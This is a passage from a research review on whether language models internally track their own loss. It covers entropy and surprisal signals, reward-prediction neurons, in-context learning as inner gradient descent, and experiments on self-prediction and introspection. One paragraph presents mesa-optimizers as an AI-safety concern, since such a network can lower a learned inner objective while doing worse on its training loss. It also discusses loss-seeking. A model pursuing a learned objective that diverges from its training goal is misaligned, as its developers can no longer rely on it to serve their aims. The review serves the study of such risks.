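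Yang and colleagues confirm that post-training greatly lowers entropy, though they did not compare a model's own text with text by others. They report entropy as perplexity, which is roughly the number of likely next tokens. Post-training typically reduced perplexity by a factor of two to five, and at the start of a reply it sometimes fell from 12 to 1.2 (about 2.5 to 0.2 nats). In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, training on example dialogues had the larger effect, reducing perplexity by 42.3%, compared with 20.5% for training on preferences. In the 13-billion-parameter version, preference training had the larger effect, at 25.6% compared with 14.9%.

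The preferred explanation does not involve a model recognising its own text. In one experiment, a base model with 70 billion parameters wrote most of a reply, and a small post-trained model supplied a single word wherever the base model was uncertain. Most of these words came early in the reply, and the entropy of the base model's predictions soon dropped. Apparently the base model could already produce predictable replies, and needed only a few words in an assistant's style to start doing so.

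"Recognition" may therefore be too strong a word for what the entropy measurements show. A model's own text consists mostly of tokens it considered likely, so a component that becomes more confident after unsurprising text will respond differently to that text without representing who wrote it. This added confidence would also make the next tokens less surprising, which would keep the loss on the model's own text low. The model would not be choosing outputs based on the loss they would produce, although its behavior could resemble loss-seeking.

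A prior plan can affect entropy too. When asked to think of a food and describe it, the post-trained model chose the same few foods far more consistently than the base model did. G. and Lindsey then inserted the opening words of a reply about a particular topic. In all eight subjects they tried, from foods to philosophers, the post-trained model's later entropy was higher if the question had left the topic open than if it had asked for that topic. The base model showed the opposite pattern. They interpret the post-trained model's higher entropy as the effect of contradicting a plan it had already formed.

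When asked, post-trained models can also say that part of a reply was not theirs. This ability seems to use a different mechanism from the surprisal signal, one that compares the reply with a record of what the model had intended to say. G. and Lindsey found that the information used for this judgment lay outside their representations of entropy and surprisal. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that whether a model says inserted text is not its own depends on the model's earlier internal states. A model's reports about its own text are therefore a poor guide to its surprisal signal, which may be active even when the model reports nothing.

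### Expected reward and reward-prediction error

Excess surprisal is a kind of prediction error: the loss a model incurred minus the loss its own distribution implied. Neuroscientists use a similar quantity for reward. Dopamine neurons fire more when a reward exceeds expectations and less when it falls short. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for counterparts to these neurons in language models solving problems, where the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

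The researchers first trained a small nonlinear probe to estimate the chance that the model would answer correctly. They then removed most of the probe's inputs and found that under 1% of the numbers in the residual stream were enough. They call these numbers value neurons, although "neuron" usually refers to an MLP unit. Before the model had written anything, the value neurons distinguished questions it would get right from questions it would get wrong with an average score of 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. Question length alone scored 0.62, and the probability of the model's next token scored 0.48. Confidence about the next token therefore did not predict success on these tasks, which shows how different expected reward is from expected loss.

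Xu and colleagues looked for what they call dopamine neurons by having a model complete a solution many times from the end of each paragraph and counting how often it succeeded. The change in success rate from one paragraph to the next measures how much the new paragraph helped or hurt the model's chance of success. A second probe, again with very few inputs, predicted the larger changes. One number in layer 5 peaked where the model found a crucial step and dipped where it made a logical mistake.

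The probe was also useful for choosing between continuations. At the end of each paragraph, the models produced four continuations and kept the one with the best probe score. On competition mathematics problems, this gave an average accuracy of 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random. Choosing the continuation with the highest average log-probability, and so the lowest loss, gave 64.2%, slightly worse than random.

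In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, setting the value neurons to zero in one early layer at a time reduced accuracy on the same problems from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons left accuracy at 74.6%, and zeroing those that mattered most to a probe for the next token left it at 76.4%. Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 hardly affected accuracy on simple factual questions.

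Xu and colleagues treat this evidence as preliminary. The selected numbers may include some of the few in any residual stream that have unusually large values, and removing those could damage a model whatever they represent. The result for simple facts does not rule this out, because a little damage at every token would harm a long solution much more than a one-phrase answer. The experiments still suggest that problem-solving models contain information about expected reward and about changes in it. They do not show whether the same models also represent their loss, because whether a step is correct does not determine how predictable it is.

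### Whether the signal lowers the loss

Past surprisal could help a model predict because it indicates how reliable the text is. Suppose 5% of documents are full of errors and the rest are clean, and that an unexpected token turns up 30% of the time in faulty documents and 2% of the time in clean ones. After one unexpected token, the chance that the document is faulty rises from 5% to 44%, and after two in a row it rises to 92%.

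A model that kept track of this would now assign a 28% probability to another unexpected token, while one that did not would still assign 3.4%. In predicting whether the next token will be an expected one, the first model would have an average loss of 0.59 nats and the second 0.97. A model might detect faulty text in other ways, such as by recognising misspellings, but surprisal works for any kind of oddity, including kinds the model has never seen.

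Rocki (2016), in *Surprisal-Driven Feedback in Recurrent Networks*, gave an LSTM, a network that reads text in order and updates a fixed set of numbers at each step, the surprisal of the latest character as an extra input. He reasoned that some parts of a text are inherently unpredictable, and that recent surprisal should help a network distinguish them from predictable parts. In the source code of a Wikipedia page, for example, the tag that introduces a date is easy to predict, but the date itself is not.

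On held-out Wikipedia text, the network with the extra input had a loss of 1.39 bits per character, compared with 1.45 for Rocki's ordinary LSTM, a difference of about 0.04 nats. An LSTM already has the information it needs to compute surprisal, because its state determined the last prediction and the new character is in its input. If the improvement came from the extra input, the ordinary network had not learned to compute surprisal well enough by itself. That would mean a record of past loss can help a predictor, but training does not always produce a good one.

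No comparable measurement seems to exist for the surprisal representation in transformers. G. and Lindsey measured only entropy, and a change in entropy does not determine how the loss changes. The two can even move in opposite directions, as Cao and colleagues found for instruction tuning.

The missing experiment would remove the surprisal directions while a base model reads ordinary human text and measure the loss on later tokens. The loss should rise most after passages that are unusually noisy or unusually predictable, where recent surprisal best helps predict what follows. Removing random directions of the same size, and directions that track only word rarity, would show how much of the rise was due to surprisal.

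## Prediction errors inside in-context learning

A model could use its errors on solved examples in a prompt to work out the task as well as to set its confidence. Some small transformers do something like this in their activations by fitting a temporary model to the examples, computing its errors and correcting it. These are the temporary model's errors, not the network's own loss. Researchers disagree about whether large language models compute anything similar.

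### Gradient descent in the activations

In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. For example, a language model shown a few countries and their capitals can supply the capital of the next country. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that transformers do this by carrying out gradient descent during the forward pass. They mostly studied regression problems, where each example pairs an input $x$ with an answer $y$ and the network must predict the answer to a new input.

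The simplest temporary model, or inner model, predicts $wx$. Its inner loss on the examples is

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2$$

and a step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the inner weight by

$$\Delta w = \eta \sum_i (y_i - w x_i)\, x_i$$

Each term is the error on one example multiplied by that example's input. Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the step size is 0.1, and $w$ starts at 0. The errors are 2 and 4, so $\Delta w = 0.1 \times (2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = 1$. With $w = 1$ the errors are 1 and 2, so the next step adds $0.1 \times (1 \times 1 + 2 \times 2) = 0.5$ to $w$.

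| Steps taken | Inner weight | Errors on the examples | Inner loss | Prediction for $x = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 and 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.625 | 4.5 |

A transformer can do this with one attention layer per step. Attention computes a query, a key and a value for each token, then adds to each token the values of the others, weighted by how well their keys match its query. In the construction, each token holds one example, the queries and keys are the inputs, and the values are the errors. The construction also leaves out the softmax that normally turns the matches into weights, which makes the attention linear. Token $j$ then receives

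$$-\eta \sum_i (y_i - w x_i)\, x_i x_j = -\Delta w\, x_j$$

Each layer subtracts $\Delta w\, x_j$ from the number in token $j$'s answer slot, which leaves the error that the updated inner model would make. The network never stores $w$ itself. In the example, the slots go from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2, and then to 0.5 and 1. The slot for the new input, 3, starts at 0 and falls to −3 and then −4.5. Reversing the sign gives the prediction.

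The layer does not need to compute errors for the first step. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that when $w$ is 0, the error on each example is just its answer, so the layer needs only the sum of each answer times its input. From the second step onwards, the layer has to subtract its current predictions from the answers. If it kept using the original answers, it would add 1 to the weight at every step, passing the correct value of 2 and continuing to 3 and 4. Evidence that a network represents errors must therefore come from networks that take at least two steps.

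### Evidence from small transformers

von Oswald and colleagues trained small networks on random linear rules, usually with ten examples of a ten-dimensional input. Every problem was new, so memorising answers would not help. A network with one linear attention layer reached the same loss as a single step of gradient descent with the best step size. Averaging its weights with the constructed ones, after correcting for a difference in scale, left the loss unchanged. The network and gradient descent also got worse in the same way on inputs from outside the training range. This is a very close match, but a single step says little about errors.

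A network that applied the same layer twice outperformed two steps of plain gradient descent but matched GD++, a variant that also transforms the inputs at each layer to make the inner loss easier to minimise. Averaging the network's weights with the constructed ones again did not raise the loss, so this network probably computes inner errors between its two steps. A network with five separate layers behaved like GD++ once the researchers had tuned ten extra numbers, but averaging the weights then raised the loss. A single layer of ordinary softmax attention could not match even one step of gradient descent.

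*No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that these results are less impressive than they look. A single linear layer can represent so few functions that it is almost certain to match gradient descent, and the adjustable numbers in GD++ make a good fit easier to find. The second point applies less to the two-step network, whose weights also matched.

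These experiments trained the networks directly on in-context regression. To get closer to how language models learn, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained transformers only to predict the next observation in a sequence (*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, 2023). In the simplest case, each observation was a matrix times the previous observation, plus noise, with a new random matrix for every sequence. The proposed inner model is an estimate of this matrix, and the inner loss is the estimate's squared error on the transitions seen so far.

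In standard softmax transformers, the first layer learned to combine each observation with the one before it, producing the input-answer pairs the construction requires. Networks with seven attention layers predicted about as well as seven steps of the proposed algorithm, even though the researchers had tuned the algorithm for accuracy rather than similarity to the network. The networks could also solve regression problems, which they had never trained on.

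This is better evidence for a learned fitting procedure than for an explicit error signal. The algorithm that best described the deeper networks uses most of its layers to transform the inputs, then takes one gradient step. In the worked example, it would divide the new input, 3, by the sum of the squared inputs, 5, and multiply the result by the sum of each answer times its input, 10. That gives the exact answer, 6, without computing any errors. Using two probes, the researchers found the transformed inputs in the activations and a guess at the next observation that improved from layer to layer. They conclude that the networks combine this method with repeated correction, but neither probe tested for the errors themselves.

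In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved that, under a certain condition on the data, next-token training produces a network that takes one step of gradient descent on an inner least-squares problem. The proof does not cover repeated steps.

### Disagreement over the small models

Later work has made it less certain that transformers trained on regression use gradient descent. When each input and answer is a single number, the best inner weight has an exact formula, the sum of $xy$ divided by the sum of $x^2$, which gives $10/5 = 2$ in the worked example. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a transformer that computes this formula, using layer normalization for the division. Its experiments suggest that different training runs may produce different methods, and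 it calls the evidence that training produces gradient descent "still unclear". *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (November 2026), a follow-up, gives a similar construction for masked attention but still cannot fully explain the trained network.

Other experiments tested transformers on problems that differed from those in training. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reports that scaling the inputs of a 12-layer transformer by ten multiplied its squared error by $10^8$. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025), transformers failed on shifted data that ordinary least squares still fitted exactly.

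How much this counts against gradient descent depends on whether the inputs grow or only the answers do. A step size that suits one range of inputs can make the error grow in another. If the inputs in the worked example were 10 and 20 instead of 1 and 2, with answers of 20 and 40, the first step would take $w$ from 0 to 100, and later steps would increase the error further. But if only the answers grew tenfold, gradient descent from zero would make predictions ten times as large, and its squared error would rise by a factor of 100. A much larger increase in that case would be hard to reconcile with gradient descent.

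*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) concludes that the theory is unsettled even for the simple problems where in-context learning works. The two-step linear network is still the clearest case of a transformer that computes inner errors, but it is far simpler than a language model.

### Pretrained language models

The original proposal was a hypothesis about how in-context learning works in language models, but the experiments did not test it in language models. Damai Dai and co-workers made the stronger claim that examples in a prompt affect a GPT-style model much as fine-tuning on those examples would. In this version, gradient descent acts on the language model itself instead of on a small model inside it.

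*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on a model with 1.3 billion weights. It used cosine similarity to measure whether the examples and fine-tuning moved the attention outputs in similar directions. Across five datasets, the trained model scored between 0.04 and 0.17, while models with random weights, which cannot learn in context, scored between 0.04 and 0.18. A second measure, based on where the model directs its attention, favoured the trained model on only some datasets.

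Deutch and colleagues also point out that in fine-tuning, the update to one layer depends on gradients from all the layers above it, whereas examples in a prompt can affect a layer only through the layers below. A version of fine-tuning that respects this limit raised the average similarity of the attention outputs from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low. These results are strong evidence against the claim about fine-tuning, but they acknowledge that the results do not rule out a small inner model.

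The broadest challenge to both versions comes from Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*. They argue that training a network on regression problems shows what transformers can learn, and not what language models do learn from ordinary text. They then tested LLaMA-7B in three ways:

- **Weights.** At LLaMA's size, the constructed key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros, but LLaMA's are much less sparse.
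- **Order.** Gradient descent on a whole set of examples gives the same result in any order. LLaMA's predictions changed with the order of the examples, and changed more than they did under fine-tuning methods that are themselves sensitive to order.
- **Outputs.** The researchers either put up to eight examples in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on them. The ten most likely tokens differed more between these two methods than between two orderings of the same prompt. Fine-tuning on eight news articles gave 42% accuracy at classifying their topics, and it took 512 articles to reach 69%.

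The sparsity result is the weakest of these, because a network could carry out the same computation in rotated coordinates, where the matrices would have few zeros. The result on order rules out plain gradient descent. But a language model's attention cannot look ahead, so an inner learner would correct early examples using fewer examples than later ones, which could make it sensitive to order too. The outputs show that in-context learning differs from fine-tuning the whole model or the value weights of one layer, but the researchers could not test every possible inner model.

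A more basic problem, raised in the LessWrong essay, is that a model completing a list of capitals already knows the capital of Germany, and the examples mainly show it which task to do. *Learning without training* (2025) describes earlier evidence that replacing the answers in a prompt with random ones often does little harm. A model that learned by correcting its errors on those answers should do much worse. In such cases, models probably recognise a familiar task instead of fitting a new rule.

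### Error-driven adaptation to sentence structure

The best evidence of error correction in pretrained models comes from grammar. English speakers can say "gave the child the ball" or "gave the ball to the child", and hearing one form makes people more likely to use it next. The effect is stronger when the form is unusual for the verb. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) found the same pattern in language models, as one would expect if they adapted in proportion to their errors. But a model that updated its probabilities by Bayes' rule could also show this pattern without computing an error.

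Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, looked for the prediction error inside three Llama models. They defined it as $e = b - s$, where $b$ is the model's usual preference, from 0 to 1, for the "to" form with a given verb, and $s$ is 1 if the example used that form and 0 otherwise. If $b$ is 0.9, the error is −0.1 when the example uses the "to" form and 0.9 when it does not. Apart from its sign, this error has the same form as the push that next-token training gives to a logit, so it is closer to the network's own prediction error than anything in the regression experiments.

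Researchers added activations from prompts with example sentences to the model's activations on a new sentence with no examples. In Llama-2-13B, activations from layer 15 onwards made the model favour the form used in the examples. Editing the error value in these activations changed the size of this effect as error correction predicts. Without the edit, however, unusual examples did not have the stronger effect they have in an ordinary prompt.

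An error can therefore be decoded from the activations, but the experiment did not show that the model normally uses this information. Much of the measured error also reflects which form the examples used, so editing it may mostly change how the model represents that form. The real correction could depend on other token positions, since Zhou and colleagues took activations only from the verb.

### Inner loss and training loss

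The two-step regression network contains the inner errors and uses them, which lowers its loss. If the correct answer for the input 3 is 6, the network's squared loss falls from 18 to 4.5 to 1.125 as the inner loss falls from 10 to 2.5 to 0.625. Both losses include a factor of one half.

But the two losses fall together only because the new input follows the same rule as the examples. If the right answer were 0, the inner loss would fall as before, while the network's own loss would rise from 0 to 4.5 to 10.125. Nothing in the network would reflect this increase, because the inner loss covers only the examples.

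Inner errors also differ from surprisal. Suppose the network predicts 4.5 for an input of 3, and the pair (3, 6) then joins the examples, so the prediction was off by 1.5. The network fits the inner model again from the start, using all three pairs. After two steps, the inner weight is 1.68, which leaves an error of 0.96 on the new pair. The network's original error of 1.5 does not appear in this calculation.

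Some researchers still regard the inner loss as an objective that the network has learned. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself runs an optimization process. Training produced weights that define the inner loss and reduce it on sequences the network has never seen, although the developers never wrote that loss into the network. Von Oswald and colleagues describe their sequence predictors as a toy model of this phenomenon and caution that it needs more study outside controlled settings. The idea matters for AI safety because a network can keep reducing its inner loss while doing worse on the loss used to train it, as in the case where the right answer is 0.

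This kind of optimization is still far from loss-seeking. The network adjusts only the inner model, and it cannot lower the inner loss by choosing a different output because that loss does not include its prediction for the new input. The two-step network is more relevant to the claim that training needs an existing representation to build on. It started with random weights and learned to compute errors because doing so improved its predictions.

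## Models asked to predict their own answers and knowledge

Researchers also test for self-knowledge by training or prompting a model to predict how it will answer, or whether its answer will be right, and comparing the prediction with what the model then does. Models are often fairly good at this, but the results are hard to interpret. A model might succeed by recognizing which questions are hard for everyone, and the training might create the estimate it was supposed to reveal. Very few of these experiments test whether models can predict quantities as close to the loss as entropy or surprisal.

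### Rating an answer and predicting knowledge

Much of this work goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which studied base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. In the simpler of its two methods, a model answers a question, then reads the question and its answer again and chooses between "(A) True" and "(B) False". The probability it gives to "(A)", called P(True), is its estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct.

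With 20 worked examples in the prompt, the largest model's ratings were reasonably well calibrated, and the answers it rated above 0.5 were correct much more often than its answers overall. Without the examples, most ratings were close to 0.5 and calibration was poor. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it rated one of them also helped, mainly when the answers were short.

P(True) does not require self-knowledge, because whether an answer is true is a fact about the world, and a model could rate another source's answer in the same way. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models than their own.

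Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to read a question and estimate, before answering, the probability that it knows the answer, which they call P(IK), for "I know". They first had the model answer each training question 30 times. For example, if 20 of the answers were right, the question went into the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They then added a new output to the network and trained it together with all the existing weights.

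P(IK) estimates the share of the model's answers that are right. This share approximates the total probability the model gives to right answers, in any wording, so its negative logarithm approximates the loss on getting the answer right. For example, when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the 52-billion-weight model gave a P(IK) of 18%. When a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%. If both estimates were accurate, the loss on the right answer fell from 1.71 to 0.25 nats.

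To see whether the ability transfers, Kadavath and colleagues trained the largest model only on trivia and tested it on other subjects. The scores below give the chance that a question the model usually gets right has a higher P(IK) than one it usually gets wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and code |
|---|---|---|
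| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School maths problems (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Calibration transferred worse than ranking did, and P(IK) was usually too low on new subjects. It did poorly on LAMBADA, where it was low for nearly every passage. This result is the most informative, because supplying the last word of a passage is almost ordinary next-token prediction, at which base models are well calibrated. If training on trivia had just connected the new output to an existing estimate of uncertainty about the next word, P(IK) should have worked well there. The unfamiliar format may partly explain the result, but much of what the model learned seems to have been specific to trivia.

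### Hard questions and model-specific knowledge

A high P(IK) might only mean that a question is easy. Most models know the capital of France and few know the details of an obscure treaty, so a model could estimate its chances of answering correctly from the question alone. Evidence of self-knowledge therefore has to show privileged access, meaning that the model has information about itself that an outside observer of the same text lacks. The usual test is to train another model to make the same predictions about the first model and see whether it does worse.

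Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, that differed only in their training text. On trivia questions that only A answered correctly, A's average P(IK), its estimated probability of knowing the answer, was 0.463, compared with 0.408 on questions that only B answered correctly. B's averages were 0.477 on the questions only B got right and 0.409 on those only A got right. The estimates therefore depended slightly on which model made them. The researchers also trained each model to predict the other's knowledge. B predicted its own knowledge better than A predicted B's (0.872 to 0.846), but the two predicted A's knowledge equally well (0.863 each).

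Larger and newer models have not shown a clearer advantage in predicting their own correctness. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen, trained to make the same predictions, scored 78.2%. The two were about equally good at predicting either model's correctness. When they were also given the model's answer, Qwen's predictions were better for both models, presumably because it could answer more of the questions itself.

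Accuracy doesn't separate good predictors from poor ones well here, because Llama answers about 78% of these questions correctly and always predicting success would score about as well. Other evidence from the same work does suggest that models tend to struggle with the same questions. When Xiao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the combined records of eight models, it predicted each model's successes better than a copy trained only on that model's record, by an average of 2.2 percentage points.

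The best evidence that some of the information is model-specific comes from *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026), which fitted small linear probes to the activations at the end of each question without changing the models' weights. Each probe predicted whether one model would answer correctly, using activations from either that model or another. Over all the questions, a model's own activations were rarely more useful than those of the best alternative. But the three main models, which have 7 to 9 billion weights, succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so evidence that one would succeed usually applied to the others too.

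Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, each model's own activations predicted its success better than outside probes did, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The improvement typically closed about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. It appeared a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network and grew in later layers, as expected if it came from recalling particular facts. There was no improvement on mathematics questions.

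This method probably exaggerates the advantage. When the two models disagree, any sign that the other model will succeed misleads the outside probe. But this can happen only if activations contain information about a particular model's success, so the result is still evidence that they do. That information may be as simple as familiarity with the names in the question. The probes kept much of their predictive power on factual questions when the questions were reduced to their names and nouns.

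### Predicting behaviour instead of correctness

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asked models to predict their own behaviour rather than whether their answers were right, which depends on the world as well as on the model. In one task, the model sees the beginning of a sentence, such as "Near the summits of Mount", and has to give the second character of what it would write next. If it would have written "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". Other questions ask whether the model would give an even number, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model has to answer without first writing out any reasoning.

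The researchers fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then fine-tuned a different model on the same facts about the first. They tested both on datasets that had not been part of the training:

| Behaviour to predict | Llama 3.1 70B as predictor | GPT-4o as predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B's | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o's | 36.6% | 49.4% |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted itself better than the other did, so the difference cannot be due to one of them being more capable. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples, so more data did not close the gap. Before the training, GPT-4o was right about itself only 32.6% of the time, roughly what it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. Even after training, the older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one percentage point at predicting itself.

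A self-trained model might simply have memorised more facts about how it behaves. To test this, Binder and colleagues changed the self-trained GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new training contained no questions about what the model would do. Where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model relying on memorised facts would have predicted the old behaviour more often, so the predictions seem to depend on whatever currently produces the answers.

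The effect disappeared on several other tasks. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the length of a reply, the main character of a story, or the sentiment of a film review they would write. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether it would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", but GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, scored 76.5%. Self-prediction training also did not consistently improve results on most other tests of models' self-knowledge.

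Binder and colleagues suggest that the models work out the answer internally and then derive the property they were asked about. This would explain why the models fail on long replies, which do not fit into the computation for a single token. It would also explain a surprising result about calibration. Although the researchers trained the models only on their most likely behaviour, the models' predictions also reflected less likely alternatives. After self-training, the average deviation between Llama's predictions and its actual behaviour fell from 23.0 to 8.7, while the deviation for GPT-4o's predictions of Llama fell only to 21.3.

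A model that works this way can describe its uncertainty without having a separate estimate of it. Suppose that, when asked for an animal, it would write "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If it repeats this process and picks out the second letter, it will answer "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. Its predictions are perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't need to represent the entropy of the animal distribution, which is 0.90 nats. These results are therefore good evidence that models have privileged access to their answers, but weak evidence that they estimate their loss.

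### What models say and the probabilities they assign

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) question even the claim of privileged access. They point out that a model's statements may match its own behaviour best simply because no other model is as similar to it. The statements would then match a near-identical copy's behaviour almost as well, so the test should be whether a model predicts itself better than it predicts a very similar model.

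They applied this test to 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion weights, without any fine-tuning. In the experiment most relevant to loss, a model saw the start of a text and two possible next words, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and had to say which was the better continuation. The researchers compared the strength of this stated preference with the difference in the probabilities the model gave the two words in the context $C$:

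$$\log P(w_1 \mid C) - \log P(w_2 \mid C)$$

This is the model's loss on $w_2$ minus its loss on $w_1$. A model with access to its own losses could answer by reporting which is lower.

Some of the models were very similar. Two versions of OLMo-2, for example, differed only in the random numbers used in training. A model's stated preferences matched the token probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones. Once Song and colleagues accounted for similarity, however, a model's stated preferences had no special connection with its own probabilities. This was true for Wikipedia and news text, and for nonsense sentences and random words, where no right answer could make the models agree. A parallel experiment on grammar gave the same result, and the correlation between a model's statements and its own probabilities in that experiment never exceeded 0.25.

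The low correlation fits a pattern that Hu and Levy (2023) reported in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. Models' answers to questions about language were generally less accurate than comparisons of the probabilities they assigned, and the two agreed less the further a question was from asking for the next word. Hu and Levy concluded that a poor answer to a prompt does not show that a model lacks the knowledge. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) notes that Song and colleagues base their conclusion on null results, and suggests that models use different knowledge to judge language than to generate it.

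Song and colleagues may disagree with Binder and colleagues less than it appears. Song and colleagues did no training, and Binder's models also had little ability to predict themselves before training. In Binder's tasks, a model could succeed by producing its usual answer and reporting part of it. Comparing two words by their probabilities would require the model to report on the probabilities themselves, which next-token training does little to encourage. It is also unclear how much of Binder's effect would remain if the second model were as similar to the first as another training run of the same model.

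### Reading out an estimate or creating one

Fine-tuning can teach a model to report its uncertainty either by training it to output an estimate it already computes or by training it to compute a new one. The result shows that next-token training produces a representation of the model's uncertainty only if the estimate existed before fine-tuning. Otherwise, it shows that a network can learn such an estimate when trained to.

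Both P(IK) and the correctness predictors of Xiao and colleagues came from fine-tuning, so either explanation could apply. The same is true of the small add-ons with which Nakkiran and colleagues taught base models to forecast their own answers. Several controls help, but each rules out something different:

| Control | What a positive result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A small probe predicts well from frozen weights | Fine-tuning put the information into the network | The probe may combine other information, and the model may not use any of it |
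| An untrained prompt gets accurate reports | Fine-tuning created the ability to report | The model may be judging the question instead of itself |
| A different model, trained on the same facts, predicts worse | The information is general knowledge about the questions | Fine-tuning may have created the estimate |
| A classifier that sees only the input predicts worse | The answer is obvious from the words | A capable outside model might still predict as well |

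Ashuach and colleagues probed models with frozen weights and compared results between models. The probes' small advantage on factual questions is the clearest case of model-specific information that fine-tuning could not have created, but it concerns correctness. The frozen-weight evidence for entropy and surprisal comes from G. and Lindsey, who did not compare models. Their curves were orderly for both the entropy of the current prediction and the entropy of the prediction one token later, which suggests that the activations they sorted contain some information about future uncertainty.

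Binder and colleagues fine-tuned their models, but two results suggest that the training mostly connected mechanisms the models already had. The training labels contained no information about less likely answers, so they could not have directly taught the models how probable those answers were. And when the models' behaviour changed, their predictions partly changed to match, without new training on prediction. However, the fine-tuning gave the predictions access to the model's answer, which any language model has to compute anyway.

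Tests that prompt models without training them for the task have given conflicting results. Li Ji-An and co-workers found that models could learn from examples in a prompt to predict labels computed from their own activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) showed that simple classifiers could predict such labels just as well from the input words alone, before any layer had processed them. When Singh and colleagues produced the labels with a probe trained on shuffled data, so that they depended on an arbitrary direction in the activations, the models' accuracy dropped almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

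This shows that models cannot report every feature of their activations on request, but it leaves open whether they can report their uncertainty, which is much more useful for prediction than an arbitrary direction. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), however, found that leading models had privileged access to how they would respond on its set of tests. This ability emerged in ordinary training without any special instruction, but it did not transfer easily from one task to another.

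Singh and colleagues argue that privileged access would not be enough to show introspection. All of a network's computation uses its hidden activations. When a model classifies the sentiment of a review, it uses its representation of sentiment, but nobody would say it is monitoring that representation. They want evidence of a second representation that is about the first. That seems a reasonable requirement for introspection, but answering the question about loss requires less, because a signal that tracks entropy or surprisal could guide predictions even if the network did not represent the signal as its own.

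### Asking for entropy and surprisal

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025) describes an early attempt to ask a model about its own randomness, in which the model correctly identified its sampling temperature after writing a sentence. A record of surprisal would help with this, since text written at high temperature contains many tokens the model considered improbable. But such text also looks strange to other models, and according to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a different model that sees the same prompt and text can infer the temperature just as accurately.

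The most direct test is *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, October 2026), which fine-tuned models to answer questions about their internal states, including the two quantities closest to the loss. Some questions quote a token from earlier in the conversation, and the model has to give the entropy of the prediction it made there. In others, it has to give the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, which is equivalent to giving the surprisal.

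Geiping computed each label from the same forward pass that the model was learning from, because a model's entropy on a given text changes as its weights change, and labels prepared in advance would soon be out of date. To discourage shortcuts, such as learning that "the" usually leaves many possible continuations, he also kept a table of the most common label for each token and gave less weight to examples whose labels matched the table. The table is a simple test of how well a model could do with such shortcuts alone.

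These are the results in free conversation for LFM2.5, a model with about 8 billion weights, when its training covered only questions about its output distribution:

| Question | Most common answer | Lookup table | Trained model | Trained model, where the table was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the prediction | 18.8% | 21.8% | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| Probability of the token that came next | 26.3% | 26.3% | 36.1% | 25.2% |

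The model learned to use more than the token's identity when reporting its entropy. It did less well at reporting the probability of the next token, but that question is harder because only the exact whole percentage counts as correct. Training on twelve question types at once lowered the two scores to 42.5% and 32.5%.

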